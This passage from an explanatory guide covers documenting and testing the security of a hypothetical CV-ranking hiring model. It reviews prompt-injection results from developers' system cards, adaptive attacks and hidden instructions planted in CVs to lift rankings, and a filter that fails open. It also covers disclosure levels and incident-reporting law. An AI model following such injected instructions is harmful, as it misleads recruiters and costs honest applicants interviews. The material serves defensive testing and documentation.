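Google tests Gemini with adaptive attacks. In one, the attacker generates many injections, tries them on the model, discards the failures and develops the promising ones until one works. *SecurityWeek* reports that this attack's success rate in an email scenario fell from 99.8% for Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% for Gemini 2.5, after Google trained the newer model to resist such attacks. The results come from *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). A fixed test might have made either model look safe. Google argues in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is. Its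 own test is also demanding because each injection has to extract private information from conversations the attacker hasn't seen.

An applicant can't easily adapt to the hiring model, since the only feedback may be a rejection three weeks later. But someone who opens an employer account can submit the same CV repeatedly with a different hidden line each time, see each ranking immediately, and sell the best wording to applicants. The company's testers should therefore have an employer account too.

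Fixed tests are still worth running because the company can repeat the same attacks after each monthly retraining and see whether the new version has become easier to fool.

### What the developers' system cards report

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish test results for prompt injection. The table gives figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). The Anthropic figures are as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan is a company that tests AI systems against attacks.

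| Model | Test | How success is counted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 selected attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | Share of scenarios | 0% |

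The two figures for Astra differ by a factor of about 40. Repetition explains only part of this, since 15 independent attempts, each with a 0.21% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 3% of the time. The attacks were also different. OpenAI's attacker comes from GPT-Red, a programme described in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) that the company also uses to train its models to resist injection. The 0.21% may therefore partly measure how well Astra has learned to resist one particular attacker. For its separate jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts in each fixed set from an attacker it had not used in training, which makes those results stronger evidence of robustness.

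The Gray Swan results are the closest to comparable, because both developers' tests allow 15 attempts. Opus 5 appears to do better, but a buyer would first need to confirm that the two developers used the same attacks and the same kinds of safeguards. A buyer could check this quickly by finding an older model that both developers tested. If its scores differ, the tests weren't the same. OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on, using attacks collected by April 2026, months before Astra's release, so the 8.5% doesn't show how Astra would fare against someone adapting their attacks to it.

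The browser result is impressive, but by the 3/*n* rule, no successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of about 2.3%.

An attack success rate can be ambiguous if the developer doesn't state what it is a percentage of. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, gives 0.41% as the success rate of adaptive coding attacks on Anthropic's June models, with 200 attempts per scenario. This could mean that 0.41% of attempts succeeded, in which case an attacker would get through in about 56% of scenarios if attempts were independent, or that any attempt succeeded in only 0.41% of scenarios. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by writing out the fraction, such as "3 of 700 scenarios".

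A result also applies only to the model tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card from October, covers two other models in the same family. According to Bao Yilong of Wallstreetcn, Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and Luna 95.80%. Luna's failure rate was about 20 times Astra's, so a company that writes only "built on GPT-6" leaves out an important detail by not naming the model.

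Both developers have since released newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI adjusted when these models refuse risky requests after finding that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks. Mowshowitz (2026) shows in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's November card also has a section on prompt injection. Anyone building on these models should use the November cards, because newer models aren't always harder to attack.

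### The system around the model

The same weights can be fairly safe in one product and dangerous in another. If the hiring model could also email applicants, a hidden line might get it to send one applicant's details to another. The record should therefore describe the model's permissions, the actions that need a person's approval, and how the system separates untrusted text from everything else.

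OpenAI tested one such measure, a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, in simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The tests covered more than prompt injection. With the policy, the older GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its rate of leaking data barely changed, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

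A record that mentions "user confirmation" should state whether the model is instructed to ask for confirmation or separate software enforces it. An attacker who can override the model's other instructions might override this one too. Software that blocks a payment until the user clicks a button doesn't depend on the model following its instructions.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* lists several layers of defense around Gemini, including classifiers that look for injected instructions, removal of suspicious links, requests for confirmation, and notices to users. Removing links helps because a web address can carry private data to whoever owns the site. A developer with several layers should report results with all of them on and with each one turned off in turn, or readers can't tell which layers stop the attacks.

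Many weaknesses in AI applications have little to do with the model. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,359 vulnerabilities in 523 applications built on models that return decisions and probabilities instead of free text, much as the hiring model returns rankings. Only 35 were mainly failures to separate trusted from untrusted text in prompts and evidence. Another 376 involved sending sensitive data where it shouldn't go or exposing an application's private data. The cases come from public reports, so the counts reflect the vulnerabilities people noticed rather than the ones attackers used most. They still suggest that a company could test its model thoroughly and miss most of the vulnerabilities in its application.

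Another 78 were "fail-open" errors, in which an application carries on when a check fails. The hiring company should find out whether CVs go straight to the model when its hidden-text filter crashes. If they do, an attacker might only need a file that crashes the filter.

### The entry for the hiring model

With invented figures, the entry on manipulated inputs could begin with the system:

- Text the model reads: CVs, written by applicants; job descriptions, written by employers; ranking instructions, written by the company.
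- Permissions: the model can't send messages, open links or look up other applicants.
- Isolation: the model scores each CV separately and ordinary software sorts the scores, so a line in one CV can't reach another.
- Hidden-text filter: removes invisible text before scoring. If the filter fails, the CV goes to a person.
- Human check: contracts require a recruiter to read a CV before rejecting it. The company can't verify that they do.

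The test results would follow:

- Version and date: November 2026 version, tested from 16 to 20 November.
- Success: the added text lifts a CV by at least 10 places out of 100, compared with the same CV without it, in three runs out of three.
- Limit, set on 2 November: success on no more than 10% of CVs within 50 attempts, with the filter on.
- Adaptive testers: two contractors with an ordinary employer account, who knew how the filter worked.

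| Attack | Filter | Attempts per CV | CVs on which it succeeded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of hidden instructions | Off | 1 | 12 of 200 | 3% to 10% |
| Same set | On | 1 | 0 of 200 | 0% to 1.8% |
| Instructions inside scanned images | On | 1 | 9 of 50 | 9% to 31% |
| Adaptive | On | 1 | 1 of 40 | 0% to 13% |
| Adaptive | On | Up to 50 | 14 of 40 | 21% to 52% |

- Reading of the result: the model failed the limit. The filter stopped the fixed set, but the contractors got past it by putting instructions in visible text that a recruiter would probably skim.
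- Decision: the chief executive accepted the risk until a retest in January, and the company sent employers this table.
- False alarms: the filter removed genuine text from 6 of 500 ordinary CVs. All six were searchable scans, which store their text in an invisible layer. The company now sends such files to a person.
- Not tested: small changes of wording that contain no instruction; instructions in job descriptions; CVs in languages other than English.

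## Deciding who sees what, and judging what others have published

In its entry on poisoning, the hiring company admits that someone controlling one recruiter's account could submit 250 dishonest ratings in three months without exceeding the limit. This detail helps an employer judge the risk, but can also help someone plan an attack.

### Does security documentation help attackers?

Appel proposes a security section for model cards but warns that attackers could use it to design adversarial examples and other targeted attacks, especially against public and open-source models. For example, her template covers where the data came from, which defences the developer applied and how many queries a user may send, all of which an attacker would otherwise have to find out.

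*Blueprints of Trust*, a paper by staff at the software company Red Hat, cites the history of open-source software as evidence that openness can improve security. Critics once argued that publishing source code would help attackers. According to the paper, keeping code secret did not protect it, and publishing it helped people find more flaws. Developers also fixed flaws faster, partly because they coordinated disclosure and shared a catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

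The comparison with models is imperfect. A programmer can find a mistake in published code and propose a fix the same day, but nobody can find a flaw in a model by reading its 8 billion weights, and fixing it may require retraining. Attackers therefore have longer to exploit a published weakness.

But secrecy usually hurts buyers more than attackers. An attacker with an account can learn a lot by experimenting, while an employer comparing five vendors won't spend weeks testing each one.

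*Blueprints of Trust* proposes a compromise in which developers would publish the system's design, evaluation methods, governance and broad hazards. They would share testers' prompts, filter thresholds and instructions for getting past a defence only through trusted channels.

### The compromise applied to three items

Data sources should mostly be public. *Blueprints of Trust* lists provenance as essential content for a card and argues that the industry treats too much training data as secret. Buyers need to know the sources to judge the risk of poisoning, and job applicants need them to find out whether a company might have used their CVs.

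Publishing the sources of a finished dataset does little to help anyone poison it, because the company has already collected the data. Sources still in use need more care, because the attacks on web datasets described earlier relied on knowing which pages developers would download and, for Wikipedia, when they would do so. The hiring company could publish where its 200,000 applications came from, but not the day each month when it collects feedback for retraining. It could tell only the applicant which agency supplied their CV.

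Query limits can be public too. *Blueprints of Trust* lists them among the details that most system cards omit. Hiding these limits would achieve little, since customers can read them in their contracts or find them by sending queries until the service refuses.

By contrast, a copier can't easily discover the hiring company's alert threshold of 100,000 CVs a month across linked accounts without setting off the alert. A copier who had read about the threshold could stop at 99,000. The company's entry on theft gives the query limit and the alert threshold in the same line, so the company would need to separate them before publishing the entry.

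*Blueprints of Trust* is inconsistent about who may see filter thresholds. Its compromise restricts access to them, but its plan for automated cards has software copy them from the filters' settings into the cards, which it suggests offering at public addresses. A company that followed the plan literally could publish its thresholds by accident. To prevent this, every field in an automated record needs a label stating who may read it, and the software should leave unlabelled fields out of the public version.

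The compromise helps least when the developer knows about a weakness but hasn't fixed it. The hiring company knows from its own tests that instructions in visible text can get past its filter. It should restrict the exact wording that worked. But an applicant hardly needs to know more than the broad hazard, that applicants can raise their ranking by writing instructions in visible text, to try it. If the company says nothing, recruiters will trust rankings that someone may have manipulated, and honest applicants will lose interviews.

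The decision should depend on whether readers can protect themselves. Employers can do so by reading the highest-ranked CVs before relying on the order, so the company should add this advice to the test results it has already sent them. The public can do much less with the details, so until the January retest, a notice that some applicants may be able to manipulate the ranking would be enough.

The company should also set a date for publishing the full description. Otherwise, it could withhold the description indefinitely by saying the flaw isn't fixed yet. Researchers who find software flaws often give the developer 90 days and then publish, even if the developer hasn't released a fix.

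### A record with three levels

The hiring company could divide its record like this:

| Subject | Public | Customers | Regulators and auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Kinds of source, dates, number of applications, and how applicants can ask about their own | The same, with the number of records of unknown origin | Names of all suppliers; the provenance log |
| Poisoning | That a stolen recruiter's account could affect the rankings | How to protect accounts and report a theft | The monthly cap on ratings and the rules for flagging unusual batches |
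| Leakage | Results of the test with planted records, including its limits | The same, with results through the API | The planted records and the prompts |
| Copying | Query limit per account | The same, with the rules on selling rankings | Alert thresholds and the method for linking accounts |
| Manipulated CVs | That manipulation is possible, and the date of the next test | Success rates, and which CVs to check by hand | The wording that worked |
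| Weights | The security goal, and whether an outsider tested it | A summary of the outsider's findings | The full review, the location of every copy and the list of people with access |

The company can't treat the customers' version as confidential, because the attacker in its threat model is an employer with an ordinary account, and a competitor can become a customer by paying. The company should give customers only information it would accept an attacker having. If a customer's security team needs the exact exploits, the company can share them with named people under a confidentiality agreement.

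When the company marks something "withheld" in the public version, it should say who has seen the full entry. For example, if the public version says "Alert thresholds: withheld; our auditor has reviewed them", readers can check that claim with the auditor.

### How the EU divides the information

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets two levels of disclosure. Under Measure 7.7, developers give the AI Office their full Model Report by the time they release a model. They may remove only what national security law requires. Developers can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they send an interim report first.

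The full report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can use them to check what the developer counted as a pass. The samples have to be random because a developer choosing its own would probably pick flattering ones.

Under Measure 10.2, developers publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. A summary need only describe the results and protections at a high level. The developer may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

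These two reasons for removing information deserve different levels of trust. Leaving out a filter's threshold can protect users, but a developer might describe an embarrassing test result as commercially sensitive. The measure doesn't require developers to give the reason for each removal. Readers can ask for the reason, and the AI Office can compare the summary with the full report.

Neither measure provides a version for customers. The Code's separate *Model Documentation Form* does, by combining Annex XI's entries for the authorities with Annex XII's entries for downstream companies.

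Developers must give downstream companies the entries in the form meant for them without waiting for a request. The authorities receive theirs only when the AI Office asks, and it must state the legal basis and purpose of each request. Until it asks, downstream companies may have more of this information than the regulator.

The form sometimes gives different readers the same fact with different precision. The AI Office gets the number of parameters to at least two significant figures, while other readers get a range, such as 5 to 15 billion. The hiring company could do the same for access to the weights, publishing that fewer than ten people have it and giving its auditor their names.

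Some of the form's other choices are harder to justify. The form marks evidence of a model's authenticity, such as a hash, for the authorities but not for downstream companies. The hiring company needs that hash to check its base model, and an attacker would gain almost nothing from it. The authorities can also see how the developer obtained and selected its data, while downstream companies get only broad categories, such as web crawling or user data, and a general description of how the developer processed the data. Developers can share more, and the hiring company should ask them to.

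### What developers publish

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined every model card on Hugging Face in July 2024. They searched for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects, then checked what those sections contained.

| | Cards | Share of all cards |
|---|---|---|
| All model cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| With a section on risks | 64,116 | 14% |
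| With substantive content in that section | 9,668 | 2% |
| With substantive content, after removing duplicates | 2,672 | 0.6% |

About 85% of the risk sections had no substantive content. In 52,983 cards, the developer had left the default template in place, including its request for details of the risks.

Rao and colleagues suspect that many duplicates come from developers who fine-tune a model and reuse the original card. A reused card can seriously mislead readers about security. If the hiring company copied its base model's card, the card would describe a model that had never been trained on job applications.

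Privacy and security made up 3% of the risks that developers mentioned, with roughly 1,100 mentions across more than 460,000 cards. The share was 12% in a collection of risks identified by researchers and 8% in a database of real incidents. These figures are approximate because a language model sorted the risks into categories. Its categories matched human labels for 84% of a sample of 50, although a later manual check found errors in fewer than 1% of the catalogue's entries.

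The incidents also differed from what researchers expected. They gave equal attention to attacks on AI systems and leaks of sensitive information, at 6% each, but in the incident database leaks accounted for 7% and attacks for 1%. Attacks may be more common than that figure suggests, because the database relies largely on media reports, and a company may never notice that someone has poisoned its data or copied its model.

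Most cards on Hugging Face describe models that few people use, so these averages might be unfair to well-known developers. Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models in January 2026 and found keywords related to information security in the documentation for 288 (58%). The number of safety keywords depended more on the model's developer than on its popularity. Meta's and Google's cards tended to contain many, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to contain few.

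A keyword match is weak evidence that a card contains useful security information. The list for information security includes "capabilities", "availability" and "compromise", so a card could qualify with the phrase "strong multilingual capabilities" or a statement that nobody had done any security testing.

The count can also miss good evidence, because the list doesn't include "poisoning", "backdoor", "jailbreak" or "prompt injection". A statement such as "Testers planted 1,000 fake records and recovered none" would be much more informative than a general promise about security, but it contains none of the keywords. The figure of 288 is therefore useful for comparing the vocabulary of different cards, but it doesn't show how many of the 500 models anyone had tested.

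Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about its data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August, and none included the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The largest developers vary widely in transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

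Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, because the team rewrote many items and added companies. But some developers did withdraw information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for training, but it did not do so in 2025.

These are the items that bear most directly on security and data:

- **Theft:** whether the company discloses how it prevents unauthorised copying or release of the weights.
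- **Reports from outsiders:** whether it pays people who find flaws, explains how to report them, and states its policy on legal action against researchers acting in good faith.
- **Attacks:** whether it discloses defences in its own products and provides or recommends some for companies that build on the model.
- **Data sources:** the five largest sources of each kind of data, including public datasets, users' data and licensed data.
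- **Handling of data:** whether users know that the company trains on their data, how long it keeps data, and whether any outsider has direct access to the training set.
- **Incidents:** whether it discloses major security incidents and misuse.

No item specifically covers poisoning or how much training data a model leaks, so a company could score 100 without publishing a test of either. The item on theft concerns disclosure, so a company could also earn that point by describing weak protections.

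The index is most useful for finding out which questions a company avoids. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Anthropic disclosed enough on every item where OpenAI did except two: rewards for finding flaws, and the retention and deletion of data. Both concern this section's subject, and a buyer considering Anthropic in December 2025 would have known to ask about them.

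The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask for more documentation. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports also scored higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company put into answering.

### Eight questions for a buyer or auditor

A buyer or auditor can start with the security claims that matter most to them and ask the same eight questions about each:

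1. Which version of the model does the claim cover?
2. Who is the attacker, and what can they see or change?
3. What counted as a successful attack?
4. How many attempts or records did the testers use, and how many attacks succeeded?
5. Which safeguards were on?
6. Could the attackers adapt to the defence?
7. Who ran the test, and when?
8. What did the test leave out?

Rao and colleagues' catalogue includes the warning that a model "increases risk to users if used irresponsibly", which leaves all of these questions unanswered. Chae and colleagues propose a template with boxes such as "Resists role-play jailbreaks". A tick in that box would be only slightly more informative, but the template also has spaces for the test set, the success rate and the most effective attack method.

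The table applies the questions to two claims discussed earlier. One is Google's result on memorisation in its Gemma 3 report, and the other is OpenAI's result on prompt injection attacks from Gray Swan in its GPT-6 Astra system card.

| Question | Gemma 3: memorisation | GPT-6 Astra: prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The Gemma 3 models | GPT-6 Astra, but not Sol or Luna |
| Attacker | Someone who has the first 50 tokens of a training passage | Someone who can plant text that the model reads |
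| Success | The next 50 tokens match exactly, or differ by no more than 10% | At least one success in 15 attempts |
| Numbers | Sample size not given | 1,810 selected attacks; 8.5% success rate |
| Safeguards | Anyone can run the weights without a filter | On |
| Adaptation | None: a fixed prefix test | None: attacks collected by April 2026 |
| Tester and date | Google, 2025 | OpenAI, with attacks from Gray Swan; card published in September 2026 |
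| Left out | Personal details in an otherwise new sentence | Attacks developed after April |

Both claims are specific enough to test. Google's answer is weakest on numbers, so buyers should ask how many passages it sampled. Buyers can download the model, but they can't fully repeat the test because they don't have Google's training data.

OpenAI's answer is weakest on adaptation. If the 8.5% is a share of the attacks, about 154 of the 1,810 worked at least once. A company building on Astra could learn more by hiring testers to adapt those attacks to its own product than it would from the published average.

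The buyer should send any unanswered questions to the developer and record whether each reply is a figure, "unknown" or "withheld". Developers have good reason to withhold the text of a successful attack, but the number of attempts and the date of the test would help an attacker very little. The answer to the eighth question is more sensitive, because a list of untested attacks suggests which ones to try first. A developer could reasonably give that list only to auditors and trusted customers.

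An auditor can also borrow the EU Code's rule and ask for five random transcripts from each test. If the developer counted an attack as a failure because the model refused to reveal an applicant's phone number, the transcript would show whether the model then supplied the address.

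## Keeping the record current and reporting incidents

The test results in the hiring company's record are for the November 2026 version of its model. When the company retrains the model in December, employers will start using a version that nobody has tested, while the record still shows the November results.

### What makes a record out of date

| Event | Example at the hiring company | Entries to check |
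|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The December version learns from another 6,000 ratings | Poisoning, leakage, manipulated CVs |
| New tool or data connection | The model gains permission to email applicants | Manipulated CVs and the list of permissions |
| Changed base model | The company moves to a newer open-weight model | All of them |
| Newly published attack | Researchers find a better way to extract phone numbers | Leakage, even though the model is the same |
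| Incident | Someone steals a recruiter's password | Poisoning, and the likelihood in the risk register |

A newly published attack is the easiest to miss because nothing changes at the company. The record should name the person who looks for new attacks and state how often they look. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to include a post-release monitoring plan in their technical documentation. The amended Article 72, published on EUR-Lex, requires the Commission to issue a template for this plan by 2 September 2027.

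### The Code of Practice's update rules

Measure 7.6 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* has detailed rules on updating a Model Report, which the hiring company could borrow. A developer must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. The Code gives these examples:

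- One of the conditions that the developer listed in its report as undermining that case has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or permissions have changed, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
- People use the model differently, or developers have built it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
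- New findings cast doubt on the earlier tests, or much better tests now exist.

A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time", which leaves room for delay.

Developers must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models. They can skip the update if the model hasn't changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the current model counts as at least as safe as a reference model on every systemic risk.

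Each update needs a changelog entry with a version number, the date, and how and why the report changed. The reason is the most useful part, because an employer who reads "Leakage entry revised because a new prompt recovered three phone numbers" knows what to worry about, but would learn very little from "Leakage entry revised" alone. California's SB 53 similarly requires large developers to publish any material change to their safety frameworks within 30 days and justify it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

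The rule on deliberate changes would help the hiring company most, since it would require the company to test each monthly version before selling it. Training one copy with planted records takes about seven hours per pass on a single high-end chip, so training time doesn't justify skipping the extraction test. The membership test is harder to repeat because its 64 reference copies would take about 19 days to train on the same chip.

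### Tying each result to a version

The label "November 2026 version" is too loose, because the system's behaviour also depends on its instructions, filters and surrounding software. The company could number its releases 2026-11.1, 2026-11.2 and so on, record the hashes of all these parts for each release, and assign a new number whenever any hash changes.

Every test result would then carry the number of the release that the testers used, and one of these labels:

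- **Current:** the testers used the release now on sale.
- **Carried over:** they used an earlier release. The entry explains why the company still relies on the result and when it will repeat the test.
- **Withdrawn:** the company no longer relies on the result, and the entry explains why.

If the company runs its membership test twice a year, ten of the twelve versions it releases each year will go on sale with a result carried over from an earlier version. That may be acceptable, but employers should be able to see when a result has been carried over.

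The leakage test needs two sets of hashes, because the testers used a copy trained with planted records rather than the product itself. The company should also keep old entries instead of overwriting them, since an applicant who complains in June about a ranking from January will need January's record. If the API returns the release number with each ranking, the employer can identify the right record.

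### Who must hear about an incident, and when

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Contents of the first report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | The model's involvement leads to a serious incident | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm or an infringement of fundamental-rights law | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Dates, harm, people affected, chain of events, the model and its role, the response, advice to authorities |
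| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | Authority in the country where it happened; usually the AI Office if one company made both the system and its general-purpose model | No list in the article; the first report may be incomplete |
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours; the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high | Data protection authority; people affected | What happened, rough numbers of people and records, a contact, likely consequences, measures taken |
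| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police | Date, why it qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred, as agreed in December 2025 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | May state the limits of the developer's knowledge if an outsider modified the model |

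Under the Code, developers must also report every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report adds a root-cause analysis, including the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed.

Reporting requirements for stolen weights differ widely. A developer that has signed the Code has five days to report a theft. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, so a developer could have its most valuable model stolen without having to notify California. For the hiring company, the GDPR would be the strictest rule, because the company's model weights contain memorised job applications.

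New York's 72-hour deadline comes from *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), which describes the agreement between the governor and the legislature. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and Davis Polk confirms that it requires developers to report safety incidents. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the new office can also make its own rules, so developers should check the deadline again before January. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) quotes the same agreement's allowance for outsiders' modifications, which matters most for open-weight models.

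A developer that must report an incident within 72 hours of "determining" that it occurred could delay the deadline by putting off that determination. A log should therefore give separate times for the first warning, the confirmation and the decision to report.

It is also unclear when the duty to report under Article 73 begins. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the article applies. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* supports that date, since it postpones only part of Chapter III and Article 73 is in a later chapter. But the postponed part includes the rules that define a high-risk system, so the hiring company probably has no duty to report under Article 73 until December 2027, or later if the exemption for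 existing systems applies.

Once the duty applies, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. A company that retrains monthly could destroy the evidence by following its normal schedule, so it should save a sealed copy of the affected release before retraining.

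The Commission has also proposed extending the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms* reports that under the proposal, companies would notify authorities only of breaches serious enough that they must also tell the people affected. Negotiations continue, so the 72-hour deadline still applies.

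### When a researcher extracts personal data

Suppose a researcher extracts a past applicant's phone number from a model that anyone can query. Under the GDPR, a personal data breach includes a breach of security that leads to unauthorised disclosure of personal data. The developer could argue that nobody breached its security, because the researcher only sent a permitted query. That argument seems weak if the researcher got past a filter the developer had installed to prevent such answers. In that case, the developer should treat the extraction as a breach.

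If the developer published the weights, it is harder to say whether a security breach occurred. The developer itself made the data available, so an authority might treat the release as unlawful disclosure instead. The developer could still face penalties for it.

Even if the researcher meant well, the applicant may still be at risk, because someone else may have found the same prompt earlier. The developer could rule that out only with good logs. The GDPR requires controllers to document every breach, including those they decide not to report, so the developer should record its reasoning whether or not it reports this one.

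Article 73 could also apply, because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes infringing EU laws that protect fundamental rights (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025), and data protection is one of those rights. DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised the definition as vague. The European Commission has published draft guidance with practical examples. SB 53 would apply only if the leak contributed to one of the extreme harms it covers.

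### When a poisoned dataset turns up after release

Whether poisoning is a GDPR breach depends on how the attacker did it. If someone used a stolen recruiter's account to lower real applicants' ratings, they altered personal data without permission. Applicants may have lost interviews as a result, so the company should notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. If a group instead submitted invented CVs through the ordinary application form, they didn't break in or change anyone's data, so the company probably has no breach to report, even if the effect on the rankings was worse.

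Under Article 73, whether a provider must report an attack depends more on its effect than on its method. A provider that finds that poisoning made its model discriminate against older applicants would probably have to report it within 15 days, but probably would not have to report poisoning if it finds no harm.

The Code's five-day rule is a poor fit for poisoning because it covers cybersecurity breaches resulting from the model's involvement, whereas poisoning is an attack on the model. A developer that discovers poisoning could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report under this rule, but the discovery may still be a near miss that requires an updated Model Report.

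Whatever the law requires, the hiring company should tell employers which releases were trained on the bad data so they can reconsider the applicants those releases ranked low.

### Two incidents from 2025

On 30 June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry logged in to McHire, a site where McDonald's restaurants use a chatbot to screen job applicants, with "123456" as both username and password. They could then read other applicants' chats and contact details by changing a number in a request, and these numbers went up to about 64 million. Paradox.ai, which makes the chatbot, disabled the login that evening and fixed the second flaw the next day.

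Paradox.ai published its report of the incident on 9 July, the same day the researchers published theirs. It said that the login belonged to a test account unused since 2019, that the researchers had viewed five applicants' details, and that nobody else had used the account. Applicants would want to know these facts, but outsiders would need the company's logs to check whether anyone else had used the account.

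In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, the Chinese AI laboratory, that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz contacted it. But the public learned of the exposure from Wiz's announcement on 29 January, and DeepSeek did not respond to journalists' requests for comment.

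Nobody needed to attack a model in either case.

### How outsiders report a flaw

Carroll and Curry couldn't find a contact for security reports at Paradox.ai, so they emailed employees more or less at random. A developer can avoid this by publishing an address in the model's documentation and in a "security.txt" file, which researchers know to look for on a company's website. Measure 9.1 of the Code requires developers to help customers, users and others report serious incidents, and to tell them about any direct channel for doing so.

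The documentation should also state:

- whether the company accepts reports about the model's behaviour, such as leaked training data, as well as ordinary software flaws;
- how soon it will reply;
- what testing it permits, and a promise not to sue researchers who stay within those limits;
- what researchers should do with any personal data they find;
- when they may publish.

### How long to keep the record

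| Material | Minimum period | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for a high-risk system | 10 years after the system goes on the market | AI Act, Article 18 |
| Automatic logs from a high-risk system | 6 months | AI Act, Article 19 |
| Documentation of a model with systemic risk | 10 years after the model goes on the market | Code, Measure 10.1 |
| Records of serious incidents | 5 years after the incident or the document's date, whichever is later | Code, Measure 9.4 |
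| Full versions of documents published with redactions | 5 years | SB 53 |

Under the GDPR, however, a controller may keep personal data only for as long as it needs it. After a leak, the hiring company can keep the times, release numbers, hashes and redacted transcripts for years. It should delete the leaked phone number once the investigation no longer requires it, and set a deletion date for the sealed copy of the weights.

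### The log for the hiring model

With invented events, the company's log after a leak could read:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 November, 09:40 | A researcher reported that an error message from release 2026-11.1 contained a name and phone number that were not in the CV she had submitted. The company counted its 72 hours from her email |
| 23 November, 14:00 | An engineer reproduced the error and found the number in the training data |
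| 23 November, 15:30 | The company saved a sealed copy of the release and its logs, then switched off detailed error messages. The release became 2026-11.2 |
| 24 November | Logs since 1 November showed 31 such messages. Four had given past applicants' phone numbers to three employers |
| 25 November, 10:00 | The company notified the data protection authority, with the cause still unknown. It recorded why it owed no report under Article 73, the Code, SB 53 or the RAISE Act |
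| 26 November | It wrote to the four applicants and asked the employers to delete the messages. Two confirmed that day and the third on 30 November |
| 27 November | It found the cause. When a damaged file produced no readable score, the software returned the model's raw text without filtering it. Each of the four CVs had remained in the training data at least 15 times |
| 1 December | It removed the extra copies and retrained from the base model, producing release 2026-12.1 |
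| 3 December | Testers submitted 5,000 damaged files and saw no phone numbers, so up to 0.06% of such files could still cause a leak. The test with planted records also met its limit |
| 4 December | The company put 2026-12.1 on sale, sent the authority the cause and published a summary |

The changelog entry for the same day could read:

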